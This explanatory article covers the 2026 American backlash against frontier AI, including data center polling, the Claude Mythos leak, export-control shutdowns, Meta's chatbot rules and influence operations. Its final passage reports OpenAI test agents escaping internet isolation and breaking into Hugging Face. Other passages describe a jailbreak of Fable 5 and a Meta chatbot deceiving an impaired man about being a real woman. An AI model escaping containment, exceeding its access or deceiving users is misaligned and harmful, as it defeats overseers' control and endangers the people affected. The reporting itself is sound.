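# Public backlash against frontier AI: leaks, media amplification, foreign influence operations and policy

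## What do backlash, leak and influence operation mean here?

The public backlash against frontier AI is the opposition, strongest in the United States, to the most powerful AI systems, the companies that make them and the data centers they run on. It began as scattered zoning disputes and became a mass political issue in 2026, when town councils, state governments and Congress all took it up. In the same months, leaks and official reports about new AI models led governments to get involved, and investigators identified networks of fake accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans worried about data centers. People tend to use the same few words loosely for all of these developments.

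### Frontier AI, data centers and backlash

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the firms that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Which models qualify changes over time, and the one behind the first public version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was near the frontier in late 2022 but is long obsolete.

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Some data centers train AI models, which takes weeks or months of calculation over huge stores of text and images. Some run finished models whenever a user types a question. Many do other work, such as storing bank records or streaming video. Sizes vary enormously. A proposal that New Brunswick, New Jersey, rejected in February 2026 covered 27,000 square feet, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box*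 (2026), while The Week's *The data center backlash* describes a facility in northwestern Utah that would cover 62 square miles.

Opposition to AI has focused on data centers partly because little else of AI is visible. Fast Company Middle East's *The real reason people hate AI data centers so much* (2026) notes that a school can ban smartphones and a teenager can lock one away, but AI offers no comparable object to refuse, and data centers are the only place where it takes up land. Data centers also need permits, which gives residents a chance to object. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* points out that a resident cannot stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model but can oppose construction at a city council meeting. Fortune (2026) found farming towns where angry residents now filled the meetings of once-quiet municipal boards.

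People disagree about how much of the anger at data centers is about AI. One poll suggests that AI is part of it. In August 2026, the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 Americans about building more data centers in the country; 42 percent supported them for online banking and video streaming, but only 31 percent for training AI models. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports this result; it was published by ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers built. On the other side, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months while views of AI's effect on the country did not change. The blogger Andy Masley argues that people object to what they believe data centers do to the surrounding area, though he admits that this conclusion suits him. In either case, people probably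 target data centers because public hearings give them a chance to object, whether they are worried about their jobs or their wells.

Backlash is opposition broad and organized enough to harm a technology's developers politically or commercially. A cancelled project or a lost election meets that test, but a bad poll alone does not. Opponents in New Brunswick met it in under two weeks, when more than 300 people came to a council room built for 80, Jefferson Public Radio reports, and the council voted unanimously to strike data centers from the redevelopment plan for the site. Nationally, Data Center Watch, a group that tracks these fights, counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The Week described the same projects as "blocked or canceled", which overstates the count because a delay can cost a developer very little.

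Opponents' most immediate demand is a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to an activity such as approving new data centers. By April 2026, legislators had proposed statewide moratoriums in at least twelve states, according to Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), which openly supports the movement. A ban, unlike a moratorium, has no end date. Voters in Monterey Park, California, passed a ban by ballot measure in June 2026, which The Week describes as the first in any American city.

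### Leaks and disclosures

A leak is information that becomes public without its owner's consent, through an accident or an insider. One example is the premature exposure in 2026 of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. A disclosure is information that a company, a government or an evaluator (an outside body that tests models) chooses or is required to publish. A company that discloses information picks the date and the wording, and often what to leave out. When information leaks, the company loses those choices, though leaked material can be just as incomplete.

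Most disclosure about AI models is still voluntary in the United States, and several groups want to change that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a call for mandatory reporting of AI incidents from the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group. It also describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would expand the reporting of safety incidents.

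Much of what residents learn about data centers reaches them by neither route. Tech Policy Press recounts how the newspaper *The Oregonian* filed a public records request for the amount of water that Google's data centers were using in The Dalles, Oregon. City officials sued to keep the figure secret because they had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Google. In Memphis, environmental lawyers and a conservation group flew a thermal camera over Colossus, Elon Musk's data center, to count the turbines running without permits. A newspaper that wins a lawsuit like the one in Oregon forces a disclosure, while the Memphis flight was an investigation. The term "revelation" covers all of these.

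Secrecy can itself become a grievance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that hundreds of residents turned up at community meetings after leaders of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed 827 acres of farmland and entered secret talks with a technology company.

### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organized effort to shape a public debate in an actor's interest. It may be open or covert, foreign or domestic. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors and executives set up to elect friendly candidates, fits this definition as well as any foreign network does. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that the fund began with $140 million. In everyday use, the phrase also suggests that an operation is hidden and hostile, which requires separate evidence.

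Platforms use the narrower term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for covert influence operations. Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines it as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the center. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) commits the company to judging behavior regardless of who is behind it or what they say, so a network can break the rule without posting anything false. The policy covers domestic and non-state actors as well as foreign governments.

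Attribution means judging who runs such a network. It may identify only the country, or also the operator, or also whoever gave the order. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one set of accounts to what was likely a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. For another set, its investigators could not identify the operators' institution.

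Reach is the number of people who saw a post, and engagement is the number who liked, shared or answered it. Breakout is when real people outside an influence operation's network pick up its content.

### Four things that pass as "foreign influence"

In June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on campaigns by China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries to hinder American AI. Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?* notes that the committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion in Virginia projects. That figure measures what opponents achieved, not how many of them, if any, had foreign help or what kind of help they had. The term "influence operation" also covers at least four different things.

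State media are news outlets that a government owns or controls, such as Russia's RT or China's CGTN. They publish under their own names, so a reader who knows the outlet can discount its coverage.

Covert fake accounts hide exactly that information. Their operators invent people, often citizens of the country they are addressing, and speak through them.

Foreign funding of domestic groups is a different case, because the members are real and may believe everything they say. The open question is who funds them. Accusations about funding circulate in the data center fights. Jefferson Public Radio mentions energy commentators who say that national environmental funders back seemingly spontaneous local groups, and a Utah developer who claimed that opponents had been bused in. Neither claim, even if true, would show foreign funding.

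Other foreigners post for profit. Content farms mass-produce posts on any subject that earns engagement, and anger about electricity bills earns plenty. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, separated networks that mislead people in pursuit of a strategic goal from those mainly concerned with amplifying content. The motive can be hard to judge from outside, because the workers OpenAI describes were probably doing a paid job too. Unlike a content farm, they had a client that wanted to change public opinion.

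### One post, several authors

In August 2026, the social platform X made an announcement about suspected Chinese accounts, which Nitzberg (2026) covered in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* reports that some of the accounts had names like Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson and shared articles from *The Southern Maryland Chronicle* about rising prices at PJM, which operates the region's power grid. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks, and those payments feed into household bills.

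The newspaper is genuine, and the core of the claim is supported. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, names data center growth as the primary reason for the high auction prices, according to Utility Dive. The effect on a given household is less certain because, as The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) itself explained, it depends on each utility's rates and on state oversight.

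Now suppose that different people share that same article, with a comment blaming data centers for the auction price.

| Who posts it | True? | Sincere? | Coordinated? | Foreign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Maryland customer with a high bill | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An invented "Thomas Jackson" in a Chinese network | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Members of a local campaign who agreed to post together | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
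| A Canadian engineer who follows power markets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lone spammer abroad who wants clicks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A neighbor who adds that household bills rose as steeply as the auction price | No | Yes | No | No |

Checking the article settles only the first column. Identifying the account's owner, motives and partners takes other evidence, and proof that "Thomas Jackson" does not exist would not change the auction price. Coordination is not a sign of deceit either. Food & Water Watch, a national advocacy group, gathered more than 230 organizations behind a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium (Gurley, 2025), and they all signed it in their own names.

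### From revelation to policy

Most arguments about the backlash assume that five steps lead from one to the next: revelation, coverage, opinion, pressure and policy. Something becomes known, journalists and commentators report it, and readers form or change a view. Some of them act on it by packing a hearing or voting out a commissioner, and officials change a rule.

Social amplification of risk is the process by which news media, groups and institutions make a hazard seem larger or smaller than its technically assessed risk, mainly through news coverage. Salience is how much an issue matters to people's votes, regardless of which side they take; someone can dislike data centers for years without that affecting their vote. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the government's agenda, sometimes before public opinion has formed.

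In New Brunswick, a plan was revealed, a crowd filled a room and a vote was held, all within two weeks. That sequence does not establish why people came. Residents may have read about the plan in the press or heard of it from a neighbor, and many may not have changed their opinions but only learned that there was something to oppose.

Foreign actors could use state media to shape coverage, fake accounts to sway public opinion, or money to fund political pressure. An operation that shapes coverage may still not change opinion, and one that changes opinion may not lead to political pressure. It takes separate evidence to show that someone tried to influence the debate, that anyone saw the attempt, and that it changed opinion or policy.

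### Chronology, 2022 to December 2026

- August 2022: Residents rally near Manassas, Virginia, against an Amazon data center, in a photograph in Newser's *Data Center Backlash Upends Local Politics Nationwide* (2026).
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2025: A campaigner tells Fortune (2025) that data centers have driven officials from office in Prince William County, Virginia.
- December 2025: Gurley reports the Food & Water Watch letter to Congress.
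- Spring 2026: Information about Anthropic's Claude Mythos leaks.
- Spring 2026: Maine's legislature passes a data center moratorium and the governor vetoes it, Jacobin reports.
- June 2026: OpenAI reports China-linked accounts posing as Americans.
- June 2026: Utah Republicans who backed a giant data center lose their primaries, according to The Week.
- July 2026: New York's governor pauses state permits for large data centers, Jefferson Public Radio reports.
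- July 2026: Protesters rally nationwide against data center expansion, as Brookings records.
- August 2026: X announces its findings about suspected Chinese accounts.
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- December 2026: Incoming committee leaders are promising oversight of AI companies and data centers, Lau and colleagues report.

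## What do people object to, and how many of them?

Most Americans do not want an AI data center near them, but the size of that majority depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Two surveys from about the same weeks differed by 22 points.

Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18, 2026, and asked whether they would favor or oppose having a data center built near them "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology." Seventy-one percent opposed it, including 48 percent who opposed it strongly, and 27 percent were in favor, with a margin of error of 4 points. Opposition was 75 percent among Democrats, 74 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

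In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Gallup has asked about nuclear plants since 2001, and opposition has never passed 63 percent. The two questions are not quite parallel, though, because the nuclear question presents the plant as a way to provide electricity, which everyone uses, while the data center question mentions only supporting AI.

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of respondents opposed new data centers in their area in February and March. In its survey of 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19, 61 percent did. Support fell from 21 to 14 percent. Opinion began to shift earlier, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). In March 2025, 65 percent of registered voters supported building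 data centers across the United States and 14 percent opposed it. By April 2026, 36 percent supported it and 53 percent opposed it.

YouGov asks a broader question, whether new data centers are good or bad for the country. In results released in late August 2026, 24 percent said good and 47 percent said bad, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), which does not give the sample size. About 60 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans said bad. A similar YouGov question from May and June defined data centers as large facilities that house servers for storing and transmitting data, without mentioning AI, and let respondents answer "neither good nor bad" (*Americans Divided On New Data Centers*, The Common Sense, 2026).

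Several other surveys put local opposition between 60 and 65 percent. UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65 percent among more than 3,200 adults. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, found the same share in August. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports comfort rather than support.

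| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Opposed | In favor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults, by phone | 71% | 27% |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters, online | 65% | 25–26% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | 61% | 14% |
| Talking Points Memo | August | 1,000 adults | 65% | Not reported |
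| Pew Research Center | August | U.S. adults | 60% "not too" or "not at all" comfortable | 26% at least somewhat comfortable |

### Why the numbers differ

In March, Gallup found 71 percent opposed to a data center, while an Annenberg survey finishing that month found 49 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer choices. Gallup offered no middle option, and only 3 percent volunteered that they had no opinion. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of its summer sample did. Gallup also polled by telephone and Annenberg mostly online, which may explain some of the gap. The two pollsters' figures for strong opposition are closer, at 48 percent for Gallup in March and 44 percent for Annenberg in the summer.

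Opposition also grows as proposed construction gets closer to home. In April, Change Research asked the same voters about building data centers nationally, in their local area and near their home. Opposition rose from 53 percent to 65 percent and then to 73 or 74 percent. "Not in my backyard" sentiment explains only part of this result, since more than half opposed building data centers anywhere in the country. Already living near one seems to make little difference. About four in ten adults live within five miles of an existing or planned data center, and Pew Research Center found that their views are similar to those of people who live farther away.

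Change Research also tested the word "AI" by including it in the description of data centers it gave some voters and omitting it for others. National opposition was 55 percent with the word and 51 percent without it, and local opposition barely changed. Public First's August survey found a larger gap in support between AI data centers and those for banking and streaming, perhaps because it named a specific use each time.

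Opposition can also soften when a question adds conditions. In Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), voters were more receptive to a data center if wind and solar would power it. The firm wrote the memo for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, so the result suits its client.

One poll is hard to reconcile with the rest. A Politico/Public First survey, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, found that 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33 percent of Donald Trump's opposed data centers within three miles of home. Both figures are far below Gallup's for Democrats and Republicans. Asking about such a short distance should have raised opposition, so something else in the question or the sample must have lowered it.

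Some of these opinions are also new. The share of adults who told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had heard nothing at all about data centers fell from a quarter in January 2026 to 12 percent by August. Among people who had heard a lot, 73 percent were uncomfortable with a data center in their area. Another 11 percent were very or extremely comfortable, nearly double the share among people who had heard a little.

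### What people think of AI itself

Worry about AI has changed far less. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 52 percent said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9 percent said more excited than concerned, and 37 percent said equally both. The concerned share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly changed since.

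That average has held steady, but the parties have switched positions. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that 56 percent of Democrats are now more concerned than excited, up from 46 percent in 2023, while the Republican share fell from 59 to 49 percent. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About four in ten trusted neither party to handle AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that few people want to stop AI altogether.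 Most thought the United States needed AI to compete, and they wanted development to slow down.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries, though international polls can seem to contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cut jobs than to add them. A Gallup survey of 37 countries, published five days later, found that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Both results can be true, because someone can enjoy using AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

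Concern about AI is somewhat more common in richer countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) found that a median of 40 percent of people were more concerned than excited across 18 high-income countries, compared with 31 percent across 18 middle-income ones. But differences between countries explain only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes, according to *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), which compared 29 countries. Its data are from 2024, before the data center fights took off.

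Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment," but the firm's own 15-country survey only weakly supports that claim. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don't Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*, citing the Financial Times, puts support for building more AI data centers at 26 percent in the United States and about 30 percent in Britain, Germany and France. Support was much higher in India (65 percent) and Nigeria (74 percent).

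### The separate grievances

More people express concern about electricity bills when pollsters ask about them directly than when asked to explain their views in their own words. In December 2025, 65 percent of voters told Change Research that they were "very concerned" about what data centers would do to energy prices. In an August 2026 survey described in Talking Points Memo, which asked people to explain their views in their own words, 10 percent mentioned utility costs. Most Americans told Pew Research Center in March that their home energy costs had risen. Of those, about two-thirds called data centers a major or minor reason, but 85 percent said the same of utility companies wanting to make more money.

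People mention water, land and pollution more often without prompting. In an April web survey described in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, including traffic and better uses for the land. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 percent in January to 49 percent in August, the largest increase among the five effects Pew asked about.

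Jobs are a source of both worry about AI and support for data centers. Seventy-one percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. Among people who want a data center in their area, 55 percent told Gallup they hoped for job opportunities. The fear is mostly that AI will replace workers, while the hope is for work building and running the facility.

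Concerns about children's safety and privacy have more to do with AI products than with buildings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect in 13 areas. The share expecting harm to children's safety online exceeded the share expecting benefits by 50 points, and the gap for personal privacy and data security was 63 points. Only medical research had more optimists than pessimists.

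Several polls show distrust of AI companies. CBS News found that people tend not to trust them to manage the technology responsibly on their own. In the August survey that asked for reasons in people's own words, 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, slightly more than mentioned utility costs.

Fear of losing control of advanced AI is common, but its strength is harder to measure. Most people in the CBS survey worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would tell a pollster that human control is unimportant, so that figure is weak evidence of how much the issue matters to them.

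### Are they the same people?

Many people who oppose local data centers do not expect AI to be bad for the country. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61 percent of adults opposed a local data center and 39 percent expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, so at least 22 percent opposed a data center without expecting a negative effect. Among people who use AI almost every day or used it many times in the past month, 60 percent opposed a data center and 29 percent expected a negative effect, so the share was at least 31 percent.

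Negative views of AI and of data centers overlap. Public First found much stronger opposition to data centers among people who think AI is bad for society. A Caltech survey of 2,247 registered voters in December 2025 found that AI users were more supportive of data centers, but Annenberg found almost no difference by AI use. In Pew's surveys, 63 percent of liberal Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI, and 81 percent are uncomfortable with a nearby data center. Conservative Republicans have grown less worried about AI since 2023, but 54 percent are still uncomfortable with a data center in their area.

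These figures describe general attitudes to AI. The Associated Press and CBS measured fear of losing control, and Gallup measured opposition to data centers, so combining their results would not show how many people hold both views.

### From opinion to action

Only 21 percent of the public comments about data centers in a database built by Prophecy Gov, an AI startup in San Francisco, mention AI. The database contains 10,202 comments from 906 public meetings held by 417 local governments in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals* (2026) reports that 90.5 percent of the comments were negative and that no one spoke in favor at 73 percent of the meetings. Water was the most common complaint, and quality of life and a lack of transparency were also in the top three.

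Those numbers come from people who chose to come, and angry residents have more reason to attend than contented ones. The setting probably also affects what they say, because a resident frightened by AI has a better chance of swaying a town council by talking about wells than about AI.

Objections vary by group. Rural residents talked more about farmland and property rights, while people in cities and suburbs raised pollution, bills and distrust of government. According to TechRadar's *New report claims 'America hates data centers'* (2026), 79 percent of commenters who identified themselves as union workers supported the data center projects, compared with 3 percent of property owners and residents.

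Other opponents protest in public, and in the summer of 2026 they rallied in dozens of states. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (August 2026) includes a photograph of a woman at a Philadelphia rally with a sign reading "Dump Big Tech." Some protests target AI companies directly, such as the February demonstration outside OpenAI's London offices pictured in Pew Research Center's global report.

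People can also act on their views by voting, but their vote depends on how much they care about an issue as well as which side they take. In a July 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 56 percent of Pennsylvania voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro, but only 24 percent approved of his handling of data centers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). So at least 32 percent approved of him without approving of his handling of data centers.

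Politicians still have reason to worry. In a fall survey by Pew Research Center, 58 percent of adults said they disliked political leaders who support building data centers locally, and 9 percent said they liked them. Forty-one percent of all adults disliked such leaders "a lot." Opponents of data centers were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic for Congress, even after an analysis in Talking Points Memo accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The survey recorded both views at the same time, so it does not establish that data centers changed their vote.

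Results differ when polls ask voters which issue matters most. Marquette Law School's national poll in August 2026 found that it was inflation and the cost of living, according to a headline listed in the forum thread *US liberal and conservative voters hate AI and data centers* (2026). After the November midterms, Townhall's *Want to Stop Building Data Centers?* (2026), a conservative commentary, cited exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor. Both results can be true because a voter can call many issues major but name only one as the most important.

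## What happens when information about an AI system leaks or is disclosed?

Between March and June 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed its plans for a model it considered dangerous, the Treasury secretary called in bank executives to discuss that model, and federal restrictions led Anthropic to take the model's successor offline. Officials acted without a shift in public opinion, as Annenberg's surveys found Americans' views of AI's effect on the country unchanged between the winter and summer of 2026.

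### Claude Mythos, March and April 2026

The content management system Anthropic used for its blog made uploads public unless someone changed a setting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported for Fortune that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the uploaded files. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 that Anthropic had never published. Many were old banners and logos, but they also included plans for a retreat for European chief executives at an English manor and a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos.

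In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model at cyber tasks and warned that later models would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could keep up. It planned to give organizations that defend software early access so that they could fix their code first. The draft had headings and a publication date, so it was probably a launch announcement. When Fortune contacted Anthropic on March 26, the company closed the store, blamed "human error" and, within hours, confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

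*How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a post by an independent programmer on iter.ca, reconstructs the accident. Anthropic had last edited the draft on March 13, almost two weeks before the story ran. The programmer thinks staff had marked the post as published but had not yet built a web page for it, which left the text readable to anyone who queried the system directly. He could still retrieve old versions after Anthropic deleted the post. He told the company at 10 p.m. on March 26, got a reply nine minutes later and found the gap closed the next morning. His explanation is an outsider's inference and differs slightly from the one Fortune's experts gave, but neither involves an insider who wanted the public to know.

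Investors reacted first. By mid-afternoon London time on March 27, shares in the cybersecurity firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had each fallen by more than 5 percent, and shares in Tenable by 8.3 percent, according to the investor site ShareCompare (2026). Analysts doubted that the news justified the fall. The bank Berenberg noted that Claude could already look for flaws in code, so the functions under discussion were not new in principle. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that analysts at another bank, Stephens, thought models like Mythos might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for security products.

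Days later, in a second accident, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, by uploading the original files along with the finished product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, judged this leak potentially more damaging to the company because competitors could study how the tool worked. The Mythos draft was less useful to competitors, but it described a danger to other people.

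Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying it would not release the model to the general public. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and more than 40 other organizations would get access. Two of the partners were CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares had fallen after the leak. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

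On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street executives at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, then confirmed it on television. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than "urgently" in Bloomberg's headline suggests.

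The leak may have had little to do with the meeting, which came 12 days later. Anthropic said on April 7 that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with American officials about the model's cyber abilities. Officials who could question the company directly did not need a draft blog post to learn about those abilities. The leak may have brought the announcement forward or made officials expect questions from the press, but neither would explain why they took the risk seriously.

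### From executive order to shutdown

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on June 2. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had already invited AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement. The National Security Agency's director uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to qualify as "covered frontier models." Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The section on this arrangement explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order does not mention Anthropic or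 Mythos.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. On June 12, the company received a directive under export control law that barred foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

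A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, prompted the directive. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company complied but objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic, which had a stake in the dispute, later claimed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its own tests showed several weaker models finding the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a flaw. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could do that too, including its own small Haiku model and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer.

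Officials gave other reasons, mostly anonymously. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post article in The Spokesman-Review, cites two White House officials who said that the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos and then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld any partner's name. One official also accused Anthropic of ignoring the voluntary testing system in the June 2 order, although agencies still had seven weeks to design it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* relies on one unnamed source for the claim that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It also reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic's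 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak.

The government did not publish the directive itself. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned three days later that nearly everything known about it was secondhand, often from people with a stake in the story. He focused more on the use of export rules, which suit a file that one party sends to another. It is unclear what the "export" is when customers around the world send questions to a model that stays on its owner's computers. He worried that decisions like this one could add up to a rule without any public process. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, pointed to an Axios report that blamed personality clashes, and noted how much of it came from anonymous sources on each side.

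The government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026) and lifted the controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupted more harmless programming requests. Public opinion hardly appears in any account of these weeks. The main actors were officials, a rival company's researchers and security experts, some of whom signed an open letter asking the administration to back down.

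### Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Staff from the legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved it. The behavior it listed as acceptable included engaging a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

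Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairments. A Meta chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on the way there and died of his injuries. The passages about children caused most of the outrage, but readers could now connect Meta's rules with a named man and his family.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation the next day and asked Meta for drafts of the rules and the names of the people responsible. Before the end of the month, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children. Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, suicide or self-harm with teenagers. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to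 explain how they tested companion chatbots for risks to young users.

The leak did not cause all of the backlash. Parents were already suing chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI less than two weeks after the Reuters story. The Meta document added evidence that a large company had considered these conversations and approved them in writing, so Meta could not blame them on a malfunction.

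### The LLaMA weights, 2023

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's permission. When Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023, it offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recover those people had already downloaded, and programmers were soon running LLaMA on their own computers and building new models from it.

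Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in June 2023. They asked how the company had assessed the risks before it shared the model, and they warned about fraud, malware and harassment. They could not point to a victim of the leak. The leak did not stop Meta from sharing its models more widely. In July, about six weeks after the letter, it released Llama 2 and let almost anyone download the weights, including for commercial use.

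### OpenAI's escaped agents, 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that the attacker was probably its own software.

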